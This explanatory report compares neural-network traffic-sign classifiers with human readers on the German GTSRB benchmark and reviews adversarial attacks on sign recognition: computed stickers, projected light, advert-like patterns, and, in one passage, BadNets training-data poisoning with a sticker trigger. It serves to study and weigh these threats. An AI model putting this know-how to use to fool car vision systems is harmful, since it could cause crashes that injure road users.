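# Traffic-sign recognition by machine: the comparison with people on the German benchmark, and adversarial attacks

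## How a car reads a traffic sign, and what an adversarial change is

Traffic-sign recognition is the task of finding a road sign in a camera image, identifying it, and passing the result to the driver or to the system that controls the car. Many cars now do this. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen had front cameras for reading signs. The software in such cameras increasingly relies on neural networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs to tell signs apart.

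In 2011 a committee of neural networks identified German traffic signs more accurately than the people who took the same test. Within a few years, other researchers made similar networks misread signs by altering pixels, putting stickers on the sign or shining light on it. How much either result matters for driving depends on where the network fits in the car's system and what the system does with its output.

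### From the camera to the dashboard

A traffic sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels in the camera image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026). A car at 108 km/h covers the last 100 metres in about 3.3 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about a hundred pictures. The camera's only evidence about the sign is a short sequence of pictures in which the sign is tiny at the start and leaves the view at the end.

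Carmakers keep their software closed, so the fullest accounts of how a car reads a sign come from research systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes one that runs on a small computer on the dashboard. Its first step is a detector, a program that finds signs in a full camera image, draws a box around each and labels it. Some detectors also identify the type of sign, as the single network in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) does in the same pass. The detector in *Beyond Benchmarks* has in effect only one label, "sign", and leaves the naming to a later step. It runs on every third frame because the hardware could not keep up with all of them. A tracker carries the boxes across the frames in between and gives the boxes around one physical sign a shared identity.

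The program then cuts out the box with a margin around it, resizes the cut-out and passes it to a classifier. The classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list (41 labels in this system), and the program chooses the label with the highest probability. Some systems also discard results whose highest probability is too low. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks, used a test system that looked for circular signs by their outline and discarded any result below a threshold, on the assumption that the detector had boxed something other than a sign.

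A single frame is weak evidence, so Mishra and colleagues' program keeps the last five labels for each tracked sign and reports the most frequent. If a label recurs often enough, with a high enough average confidence, the program locks it, and only sustained and more confident evidence for a different label can then replace it. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over classifying each frame alone. If an attacker's sticker produces a wrong label in only one frame out of five, the other labels will usually outvote it, but an error that persists can become locked in.

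A car may correctly read a sign that doesn't apply to it. Lazar and colleagues' system, a product of the chip company Qualcomm, filters out signs on parallel roads, the backs of signs and anything more than 100 metres away. It then checks whether each remaining sign applies to the car's own path before passing it to the software that plans the driving.

Cars then differ in how they use the "50". For speed assistance, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets detailed requirements. The system must work out the limit from the camera, an electronic map or other signals no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign, and must display it at least when the car is going faster than the limit. It must also either warn a driver who is speeding or hold the speed down, mainly by cutting engine power. The driver can override the speed control by pressing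 harder on the accelerator, can switch the system off until the next start, and stays responsible for obeying the real limit. The system passes the road test if it has the right limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance overall and at least 80 per cent on each type of road.

Speed assistance of this sort leaves a person driving. Driving automation is usually classified by the numbered levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. According to its chart *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person using a driver-support feature (Level 1 or 2) is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while engaged. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes functions that only inform or warn from the levels.

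Regulators treat assisted and automated driving systems differently. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated systems, which require them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules do not apply to assisted systems, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. If an assisted car misreads a 50 sign, it shows the wrong limit or, at worst, drives at the wrong speed, but the driver can notice the mistake, whereas an automated car may have nobody watching.

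### Inside the classifier

Most of the experiments on signs use convolutional neural networks as classifiers. The input to such a network is a grid of numbers. A cropped sign of 48 by 48 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, gives 6,912 numbers. The network slides filters over this grid, each a much smaller grid of weights, say three by three. At every position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. If the weights are negative on the left and positive on the right, the sum is large wherever dark turns to light from left to right, and about zero on a plain patch. Each filter's output is therefore a map of where one pattern occurs in the picture. A layer has many filters, and the program usually sets their negative sums to zero before the next layer.

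Pooling then shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This discards exact positions, which helps the network recognize a digit 5 even when it falls on slightly different pixels from one image to the next. The next layer's filters work on the shrunken maps, so they respond to combinations of patterns, such as edges that form an arc. A later layer may then respond to arcs that form the ring of a speed-limit sign. This description is simplified, since many learned filters don't match any pattern that people have a name for.

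The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a formula called softmax converts the scores for a picture $x$ into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the list has only three labels, and the scores are 4 for "50", 3 for "80" and 0 for "stop", the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the output is "50". If the score for "80" rises by slightly more than one point, the output changes to "80". Because the probabilities always add up to one, a classifier given a cropped image of a pizza advertisement will still output a road-sign label, unless its list includes a class for everything else or the system applies a threshold.

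The network's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs labelled photographs through the network and measures how far the output is from the correct label, a quantity called the loss. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats the whole process many times. The resulting filters detect whatever features helped separate the training photographs from one another. These need not be the features a driver would mention, such as a red octagon with four white letters.

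### Changing the picture instead of the weights

Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. An attacker can run much the same calculation the other way round, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the picture. An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen by calculation to make a model err, while a person still reads the sign correctly. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, who used stickers to make a classifier take a stop sign for a speed limit, start from this problem for a single image:

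$$\underset{\delta}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\; \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_p + J(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y^*)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\delta$ is the change to it, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss $J$ is small when the network's output is close to $y^*$. The other term measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the loss. Solving the problem means searching for a small change that produces the wrong label.

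Natural corruption is image damage that nobody designed, such as rain, dirt, blur or glare. It is a serious problem even without an attacker. Mishra and colleagues tested three published recognition models that had scored between 90 and 95 per cent on a standard detection measure with still images from night drives in India. On the original videos, the scores fell to between 60 and 71 per cent. The still-image set excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, but the video test kept them, so the fall presumably comes partly from those frames and partly from other features of moving video. Night driving on Indian roads is a hard case, and the drop may not be as large on a motorway in daylight.

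Rain changes pixels in ways unrelated to a network's weights, so much of its effect on a given score cancels out. An adversarial change is computed so that the effects of the pixel shifts add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 6,912 pixel values, with all the weights equal in size. Shifting every value slightly in its most damaging direction moves the score about 83 times (the square root of 6,912) as far as random shifts of the same size typically would. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example roughly shows why a change too faint to notice can mislead a network when a much more visible one does not.

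Vandalism is harder to distinguish from an attack because both are deliberate, but a vandal has not calculated the effect on a network. Spray paint may well fool a classifier, but only by chance. The two can look the same to a passer-by, and Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti so that people would ignore them. European approval rules do not distinguish them either. The performance requirements for speed assistance apply at least to signs that are uncovered, have no significant fading or vandalism, and are not hidden by the weather. A sign with adversarial stickers arguably counts as vandalised, in which case a car can be approved without being tested on one.

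An attacker can also poison the training data so that a chosen mark later triggers an error. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed this with a classifier of US signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a special sticker was on them. The rest of this report covers changes to the input of trained networks that nobody has tampered with.

### Terms for different attacks

A digital attack alters the image file after the camera has taken it, for example by changing pixel values in a stored photograph of a 50 km/h sign. A physical attack alters the sign itself or the light reaching the camera, for example with a printed patch on the sign. A physical attack is more plausible as a crime because it requires no access to the car's electronics. But it is harder to carry out, because the patch has to keep working as the distance and angle change, and a printer will not reproduce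 every computed colour exactly.

Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack on a stop sign aims for one particular wrong label, such as "speed limit 45", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label other than "stop". The success rate of untargeted attacks therefore does not measure how serious the errors were.

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights, to compute the change, such as a sticker for a stop sign. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a substitute model and then tries it on a car whose software is unknown. Eykholt and colleagues defended white-box tests partly by arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering it. Wang and colleagues, writing seven years later about cars on sale, say that no generally effective way of doing this exists,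 and they treat transfer as the realistic threat. White-box tests are still useful because a defence should be tested against the strongest available attacker, but they are a poor estimate of what an attacker without access to the model could do.

Two more kinds of attack are possible against detectors, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) developed both. A hiding attack stops the detector from recognising a real sign, so a car approaching a stop sign reports nothing. An appearing attack makes the detector report a sign that is not there, such as a stop sign where somebody has put up a poster.

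An attack's success can be measured at the level of the model or of the whole system. Model-level success is the share of single images or video frames on which the attack fools the model. System-level success means that the car's sign function as a whole is wrong when the sign matters. If a sticker hides a stop sign in nine frames out of ten, but the car detects the sign in the tenth and displays it at the junction, the attack has succeeded at the model level but failed at the system level. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, which they call spatial memorisation. With this design, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

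The two measures can differ widely. As a rough illustration, suppose there are ten such moments and they are independent. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, of working at all ten. An appearing attack that works only 10 per cent of the time at each moment has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent, of working at least once. Successive views of one sign are actually closely related, so the true figures will differ, and the difference could be large for a hiding attack that fails mainly at one distance.

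## Three views on trusting vision networks with traffic signs

Researchers disagree about how far a car should rely on a network to read signs. Some favour relying on networks because they have matched or beaten people at reading photographs of ordinary signs. Security researchers answer that accuracy on ordinary signs poorly predicts how a network will read one that somebody has tampered with. Sceptics of the attacks accept that tampering can fool a network, but doubt that it would fool a moving car for long, or that a criminal would choose such a laborious method.

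### Networks read signs at least as well as people

This argument starts from a result on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of cropped photographs of signs in 43 classes. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported that people made twice as many errors on it as their committee of networks. As an argument about driving, it runs roughly like this:

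1. Road traffic already works with human drivers, who sometimes misread signs. A machine that misreads them no more often is therefore good enough.
2. On photographs of real signs, taken from a moving car, trained networks make no more mistakes than people.
3. When a network does make a mistake, it usually reports low confidence, so the car can ignore that reading and wait for a better picture.
4. Reading signs is therefore not what stands in the way of automated driving.

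Cireşan and colleagues had evidence for the claim about confidence. In more than 80 per cent of the committee's errors, its second-ranked label was correct, and the probability it assigned to the wrong label tended to be very low. When the researchers discarded the 6.67 per cent of images with the lowest confidence, only one error remained. A car loses little by discarding an image, because its camera takes another a fraction of a second later. But if a sign is in deep shade, confidence will presumably be low for every image of it.

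The discussion of signs in their paper describes sign recognition as essential for driver assistance and reports the scores, but it does not draw the conclusion about automated driving. That conclusion also requires assuming that the signs a car meets on the road resemble the photographs in the test.

The claim that networks beat people at this task still appears in recent work. In *The Outline of Deception*, which presents a new way to attack sign classifiers, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) credit an early convolutional network with "surpassing human-level performance" on a sign benchmark.

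### An opponent chooses the worst case

Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs for their experiments partly because an attacker can reach them without access to the car's software. They also considered signs a hard test, because their plain design leaves few places to hide a change.

The argument turns on the difference between two error rates. Let $f$ be a classifier, and let $x$ be a random picture of the kind the car normally takes, with the correct label $y$. A benchmark estimates the average error rate:

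$$E_{\text{average}} = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big]$$

Now suppose an opponent can add any change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of changes that leave the sign readable to a person. The error rate becomes:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) \neq y \ \text{ for some } \delta \in S\big]$$

An opponent can choose to do nothing, so the worst-case error rate cannot be lower than the average, but it can be any amount higher. A classifier that misreads 0.5 per cent of ordinary photographs may misread anything from 0.5 to 100 per cent of them once an opponent can alter them. A larger test set doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise. One of the classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues attacked labelled 95.7 per cent of the German test images correctly, but their stickers made it misread the sign in most frames of a video from a moving car.

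An attacker can also defeat the safeguard of ignoring low-confidence readings by continuing to raise the probability of the wrong label after the output has changed. *Rogue Signs* (2018), which describes adverts and logos that a network misclassifies as traffic signs, identifies overconfident predictions on such inputs as a problem for future research. Cireşan and colleagues saw low confidence in their committee's errors, but those errors were accidental, and ones caused by an attacker need not show it.

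Failures that an attacker can repeat are also more worrying than rare natural ones. If weathering makes one sign in ten thousand unreadable to a network, few cars will pass it. An attacker who knows a pattern with the same effect can print it and put it up at a busy junction, where it may fool every car that uses a similar network.

How bad the worst case is depends on which changes $S$ contains. If $S$ included painting over the whole sign, both people and networks would fail. If it included only changes too faint for a car's camera to record, the worst case would be the same as the average. The graffiti-like stickers of Eykholt and colleagues lie between these extremes. Much of the sceptics' case is about what $S$ should contain, namely which changes still work as a car drives towards the sign, and which of those a real attacker would bother to make.

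### Why the attacks may matter little to real cars

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) bases its argument on the fact that a car sees a sign in many frames as it approaches. The sign grows in the picture, so each frame records the printed pattern on a different number of pixels. A pattern computed for one scale tends to lose its effect at others, partly because fine details disappear at a distance. The car therefore misreads the sign only over a short stretch of road and reads it correctly in most frames, so a controller that combines the frames will make the right decision most of the time. In the researchers' own trials with printed stop signs, many changes that had worked in the image file failed once they photographed the printout.

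Lu and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their title. They ask whether anybody can construct an adversarial example that works under many or most viewing conditions. They see a good prospect that such examples will turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" only if nobody can.

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make stickers that would fool a network from different distances and angles, by computing one set over many photographs. The same group extended the method from classifiers to detectors in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). In a plain-language account on Robohub, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, they claim that their altered stop sign still fools the network as distance and angle change, and that an autonomous car would not detect the sign and might crash at the junction.

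If that claim holds, Lu and colleagues' argument must rest on how a car combines camera frames. The spatial memorisation that Wang and colleagues found in commercial systems makes the argument stronger for hiding attacks but weaker for appearing attacks.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign has little reason to use an adversarial perturbation. Computing a subtle change to the sign takes effort and expertise, and the result may not work on the network in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every network, in any light and from any angle. Covering the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign is also easier than computing a perturbation.

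Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a stop sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Detectors also miss some signs in perfect condition. Gilmer and colleagues argue that designers must therefore make a self-driving car safe when a sign is missing or misread, whether or not anybody attacks it. If the designers succeed, a sticker made to fool the classifier should add little danger, so the paper doubts the value of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but reads ordinary signs less well.

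They criticised research on defences. They counted well over fifty papers that assumed an attacker who is given a randomly chosen picture and can make only a small change to it, and they described the stop sign as perhaps the most common motivating example in this literature. They could not find a real product that an attacker could attack only with an invisible change. They did not claim that sign readers are safe from attack, and they conceded that a less noticeable change may give an attacker better deniability or go undetected for longer.

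Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues are also sceptical. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), they regard an attack scenario as contrived if the attacker could use an easier or more effective method, such as covering the stop sign with a plastic sheet. They suggest that the real-world threat "may be overstated". Their experiments used drone footage of a vehicle in a desert, so they offer little direct evidence about signs. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on the blog Modern Descartes, proposes dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign as a subtler form of sabotage. Its author would worry first about internet trolls "trying all sorts of stupid things to see what happens", and only later about a sophisticated opponent.

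### Altering a sign compared with removing it

Drivers who know the junction may notice that a sign is missing or covered, and one of them may report it. An altered sign that still reads "stop" may stay up much longer. Ji and colleagues also write that a covered sign is unlikely to escape road users' attention for long. But they make much the same criticism of earlier stickers, which often cover the digits or arrows and so look wrong to an attentive driver. Their own patches follow the edge of the sign for this reason. The reply to Gilmer and colleagues therefore works only for changes that drivers overlook, and an attack that fools a network perfectly may still fail because drivers notice it.

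The fake branch is a harder case for the reply because it doesn't look like sabotage, but it hides the sign from people as well as from cars. Hartnett and colleagues concede that felling or covering a sign would likely fool some people too.

Whether this makes removal better or worse for the attacker depends on the car. In a car with a human driver, the driver can still read a sign altered with a calculated sticker and correct the car, whereas a missing sign may mislead both of them. Removal is therefore arguably the stronger attack on assisted driving. With an automated car, the human drivers around it can still read the altered sign and will expect the car to obey it, so a collision could happen at a junction where nobody has noticed anything wrong.

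The second part of the reply is that an attack can give a car a false instruction, whereas a missing stop sign can only make it fail to stop. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a study of attacks with light, lists speeding up, sudden braking and ignoring a sign as outcomes an attacker could plan for. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a pattern that a car on a motorway mistakes for a 5 km/h limit. The car might brake suddenly and be hit from behind.

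Gilmer and colleagues' attacker could also cover one sign with a picture of another. But people would see the false sign too, and a 5 km/h limit on a motorway would look absurd. Ma and colleagues designed their patterns to resemble adverts or graffiti, so an attacker could put one on a billboard, the back of a van or a shirt without touching a real sign. They argue that such patterns would arouse less suspicion than a defaced sign and would not break traffic regulations. They also report success against the sign-recognition systems of two car brands. If the patterns work as reported, an attacker has a good reason to prefer them to knocking signs over.

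An attacker may also want to harm one particular vehicle. *SLAP* (2020) considers an attack that uses a projector to hide a stop sign from a car's detector. Stickers would affect every passing car with a vulnerable detector, and passengers would become suspicious when car after car failed to stop. An attacker can time a short projection to affect a single car, but cannot do this with a fallen sign.

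These replies show that removing a sign doesn't serve every attacker as well as altering it, although it could still do so for someone who wants a crash at any junction and doesn't care about being caught. They don't address the premise that cars must cope with misread signs anyway. A car that slows at every junction on its map could cope with a hidden stop sign as well as a fallen one, and a car that checks each reading against the type of road could reject a reading of 5 km/h on a motorway. But Gilmer and colleagues are describing what designers ought to do, and their argument is not evidence that the cars now on the road behave this way.

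### Where the views agree and where they part

These views are largely compatible. A network can beat people on ordinary photographs and still fail on a sign altered to fool it, because the two results concern different sets of pictures. Ji and colleagues accept both results. Gilmer and colleagues do not dispute that attackers can fool networks, and they agree with the security researchers that a high test score does not make a sign-recognition system safe. Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars partly support both camps, since a few attacks worked every time on certain functions while most had no effect.

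The disagreement is about how much the network's errors matter. Gilmer and colleagues' premise cuts against the case from accuracy as well as the case from attacks. If a car has to stay safe after misreading a sign, then what it does next may matter more than whether its network reads signs slightly better than a person. If the car simply obeys whatever the network reports, both the average and the worst case matter a great deal. The views part on these questions:

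1. What did the comparison with people on the German benchmark measure? If those people worked under conditions unlike driving, a better score than theirs does not show that a network reads signs as well as a driver.
2. How small a change to an image file is enough to fool a sign classifier, and how much does the attacker need to know about the network?
3. Does an altered sign, or a change in the light on it, keep fooling a network as the car approaches? Lu and colleagues' argument depends largely on the answer.
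4. Do the attacks carry over to cars on sale, whose software the attacker cannot inspect?
5. Does a misread sign make a car drive dangerously, or do the driver, the map and the rest of the system catch the error?
6. Are driving models that read the words on signs harder to fool, or does reading words give an attacker another way in?
7. Do defences still work against an opponent who knows about them, and do they make the reading of ordinary signs worse?

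## The German benchmark and its contest between classifiers and people

Before 2011, it was hard to tell which program identified traffic signs best, because research groups mostly tested their classifiers on private collections of images. Published accuracies ranged from about 91 to 97 per cent, but one group had used 98 images of British signs and another about 36,000 of Spanish ones. Four researchers in Bochum and Copenhagen built the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) to test programs on the same images, and they also tested people. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how they made the benchmark and how the programs and the people scored.

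### From ten hours of video to 43 classes

The pictures come from about ten hours of driving on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010, always in daylight. The car's camera took 25 frames a second, each of 1360 by 1024 pixels, and adjusted its exposure automatically. Annotators drew boxes around the signs in the video and chose a class for each. They worked from the full camera images, so they could use the surroundings to settle doubtful cases, whereas the people and programs in the contest had only the cropped signs.

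The annotators produced 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. The images of one physical sign, taken as the car passed it, form a track. Tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, largely because the car passed some signs much faster than others. Stallkamp and colleagues cut the collection down by three rules:

1. Discard every track with fewer than 30 images.
2. Discard every class with fewer than nine tracks.
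3. From each remaining track, keep 30 images at even intervals.

The benchmark's rules removed 27 classes of rarer signs, as well as signs that the car passed too quickly to record 30 images, which takes 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. This left 51,840 images, 30 of each sign, covering 1,728 signs in 43 classes.

A car's camera takes a great many nearly identical pictures of a stop sign when the car creeps up to a junction, but only a few dozen of a sign on a fast road. Without the third rule, which spaced the images evenly, stop signs, give-way signs and low speed limits would have made up far more of the collection. Keeping 30 images of a sign instead of one preserved the changes as the car approached, including motion blur close to the sign and shifts in light and background.

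The signs in the crops range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels, and each crop includes a margin of about a tenth of the sign's size. The classes vary widely in size, and speed-limit signs make up about a third of the images.

The organisers put half the images into a basic training set, a quarter into a test set for an online stage of the contest, and a quarter into a test set for the final. They divided the images at random, but gave every set the same mix of classes and kept all 30 images of each sign in the same set. After the online stage they published the labels of its test set, so the finalists could train on three quarters of the data.

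The restriction on tracks matters a great deal. If the organisers had instead shuffled the individual images and drawn a quarter of them for the final, the training data would have included, for a typical test image, about 22 of the other 29 images of the same sign, some taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. A program could have scored well by copying the label of the most similar training image, and its score would have shown little about how well it could identify a sign missing from its training data.

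The organisers entered a look-up program of this kind in the online stage as a baseline. It compared images by their edges. With no track split between the training and test sets, it labelled only 73 to 74 per cent of the test images correctly, while dozens of other entries scored above 95 per cent. Stallkamp and colleagues could not tell whether the study of Spanish signs, which had reported 95.5 per cent, had kept its training and test images independent.

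The organisers also shuffled and renumbered the test images, so contestants could not tell which ones showed the same sign and had to label each image on its own. The final test set has 12,630 images but only 421 signs, with 30 images of each. One difficult sign can therefore cause up to 30 errors and lower a contestant's accuracy by up to 0.24 percentage points.

### The online stage

The contest was part of the 2011 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) report on the contest's online stage, which attracted more than 20 teams. The teams had the training images for seven weeks, then had three days in January 2011 to label the test images and upload their answers.

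At first the organisers set no limit on entries, and a few teams submitted many that looked like small variations on the same program to the public leaderboard. Keeping the best-scoring of many variations in effect fits the program to the test images. The organisers limited entries to ten partway through the stage. They also couldn't rule out that somebody had labelled images by hand, so they held the final at the conference with unpublished images.

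The leading program, from the research institute IDSIA in Lugano, scored 98.98 per cent, according to GTSRB's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*. A network from New York University scored 98.97 per cent, and people scored 98.81 per cent. The conference paper gives the human score as 99.81 per cent, which would have put people first. This is presumably a misprint, because the paper lists people below the New York network and describes the best programs as comparable to people.

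### How people took the test

In the online stage, 36 people labelled about 350 randomly chosen images each. The screen showed each cropped image at its original size and again at a height of 190 pixels. People clicked a button to choose the class, and the next image appeared immediately. Some reported that they had mislabelled images through an accidental double-click or a slip of the mouse, and Stallkamp and colleagues expected a few changes to the program to raise the human score in the final.

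For the final, the organisers added a third copy of each image, enlarged and with stronger contrast, to help with dark or washed-out pictures. Thirty-two people took part, each classifying up to 400 randomly chosen images. Only one person saw each test image, so the average accuracy of 98.84 per cent describes the group as a whole. This is 0.03 percentage points above the online figure, but the two stages used different images, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

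Individual scores varied, but a low score might only mean that the person had been given a difficult batch of images. To rule this out, Stallkamp and colleagues wanted one person to label the entire final test set of 12,630 images, which would take more than ten hours at three seconds an image. Eight candidates labelled the same 500 images from the earlier test set, and the one with the highest score then labelled all the final images, over several sessions to limit fatigue.

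The trial also gave this person some practice with the crops, in which signs often look unfamiliar. None of the 500 images showed a sign from the final test, because the organisers had kept the tracks separate. The chosen person scored 99.22 per cent.

### Classifiers that work from measured edges

Besides the images, the organisers supplied several sets of ready-made measurements so that researchers with no background in image processing could enter. The most useful was the histogram of oriented gradients, which describes a picture by the directions of its edges. A program scales the crop to 40 by 40 pixels and calculates how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It divides the picture into 64 cells of 5 by 5 pixels and adds up the edges in each cell in eight groups by direction. Then it adjusts for contrast within overlapping blocks of two by two cells. The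 49 blocks, each with four cells and eight directions, give a list of 1,568 numbers.

Linear discriminant analysis was the organisers' own baseline for the final. It treats each list as a point in a space of 1,568 dimensions and assumes that the points of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. The clouds have different centres but the same shape. Under this assumption, the most probable class for a picture with measurements $x$ is the one with the highest score:

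$$s_c(x) = \mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the training points in class $c$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes, and $\pi_c$ is the proportion of images in class $c$. Everything except $x$ is fixed after training, so labelling an image takes only 43 weighted sums. This method scored 95.68 per cent.

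The method achieved that score with measurements that distinguish dark-to-light edges from light-to-dark ones. With the same cells and blocks but without this distinction, it scored 93.18 per cent.

A team called CAOR applied a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to the same measurements. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the top left cell contains more than a certain amount of vertical edge, with a class label at the end of each path. CAOR trained 500 trees, each on a random part of the training data. At each fork, the program picked the best test from a small random selection of measurements. The trees therefore err on different pictures, and a majority vote is more reliable than any single tree. The forest scored 96.14 per cent, less than half a percentage point above the linear method.

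Classifiers that use edge measurements can score higher than these. A team from Leuven reached 97.88 per cent in the online stage by combining the organisers' histograms with a second set computed at several scales. But the top two teams in the final used networks that learned their own filters from the pixels.

### Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale network

In an ordinary convolutional network, the layers that choose a label receive only the feature maps from the last stage of filtering and pooling, which have lost much of the fine detail. Sermanet and LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, also passed the maps from the earlier stage directly to these layers. The network could then use local details, such as the stroke of a digit, together with the overall layout of the sign to choose a label.

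The pair seem to have tested the benefit in the online stage, where they entered two otherwise similar networks with names ending in "ms" and "ss", presumably for multi-scale and single-scale. These scored 98.59 and 98.20 per cent respectively.

For the final they scaled the images to 32 by 32 pixels, evened out the contrast and discarded the colour, having found after the online stage that they could build better networks without it. They also made the training set five times larger by adding copies with small random changes in position, angle and size. The network scored 98.31 per cent in the final.

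### The IDSIA committee

IDSIA's entry was a committee of 25 convolutional networks with the same design. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-column deep neural network for traffic sign classification*, describe it as the only method to achieve a better-than-human recognition rate. Their program cuts away the margin around the sign and resizes the rest to 48 by 48 pixels, even if this distorts the sign's proportions. Each network then processes the picture in these layers:

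| Layer | Number of maps | Size of each map | Filter or pooling window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (red, green, blue) | 3 | 48 × 48 | |
| Convolution | 100 | 42 × 42 | 7 × 7 |
| Pooling | 100 | 21 × 21 | 2 × 2 |
| Convolution | 150 | 18 × 18 | 4 × 4 |
| Pooling | 150 | 9 × 9 | 2 × 2 |
| Convolution | 250 | 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 |
| Pooling | 250 | 3 × 3 | 2 × 2 |
| Fully connected | 300 units | | |
| Fully connected, one output per class | 43 units | | |

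A filter 7 pixels wide fits into 42 positions across a 48-pixel picture, so the first maps measure 42 by 42, and each pooling step halves the width. After the last pooling, each value depends on a 32-by-32-pixel patch of the picture, large enough to contain a whole digit or most of a pictogram. Each of the 300 units in the next layer combines all the remaining values, and the last layer turns the 300 results into 43 scores, which softmax converts into probabilities. If every filter covers all the maps of the layer before it, a network of this size has about 1.5 million weights, and the committee has about 39 million.

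The 25 networks differ in their starting weights and in the version of the pictures they receive. Some signs in the data are almost black, while others are pale from glare, so the team prepared four extra versions of every image:

- Histogram stretching spreads the brightness values over the full available range.
- Histogram equalisation adjusts them so that each level of brightness is about equally common.
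- Adaptive equalisation does the same separately in each small tile of the picture, which can bring out a sign that is half in shadow.
- Contrast normalisation applies a filter that strengthens edges.

With the original, this makes five versions. The team trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights.

During training, IDSIA's program shifted, rotated and rescaled every image by a small random amount on each pass through the data. Sermanet and LeCun had instead prepared a fixed set of altered copies in advance. Making new random changes on each pass makes it harder for a network to memorise individual training images and helps it recognise a sign that is off-centre or tilted.

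To label a new picture $x$, the program prepares the five versions $g_1(x)$ to $g_5(x)$ and runs each through its five networks. It then averages the 25 probabilities for each class:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_{ij}\big(c \mid g_i(x)\big)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the output of the $j$-th network trained on version $i$, and the program chooses the class with the highest average. If the networks make different mistakes, a wrong label from a few of them has little effect on the average. Cireşan and colleagues found that combining networks cut the error rate by 30 to 40 per cent compared with a single network, across several kinds of image.

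IDSIA's online entries suggest that combining networks in a committee mattered for signs too. The best entry that appears to be a single network scored 98.46 per cent, below the human score of 98.81. The entry that won the online stage averaged the outputs of a convolutional network and a simpler network trained on edge histograms. For the final, the team replaced the simpler network with more convolutional networks.

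This design needed a lot of computing for its time. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards, and the full committee could label 87 images a second on one card. Given the limited hardware in cars, Stallkamp and colleagues found it striking that the linear method came so close to the committee's accuracy with a fraction of the computing.

### The result of the final

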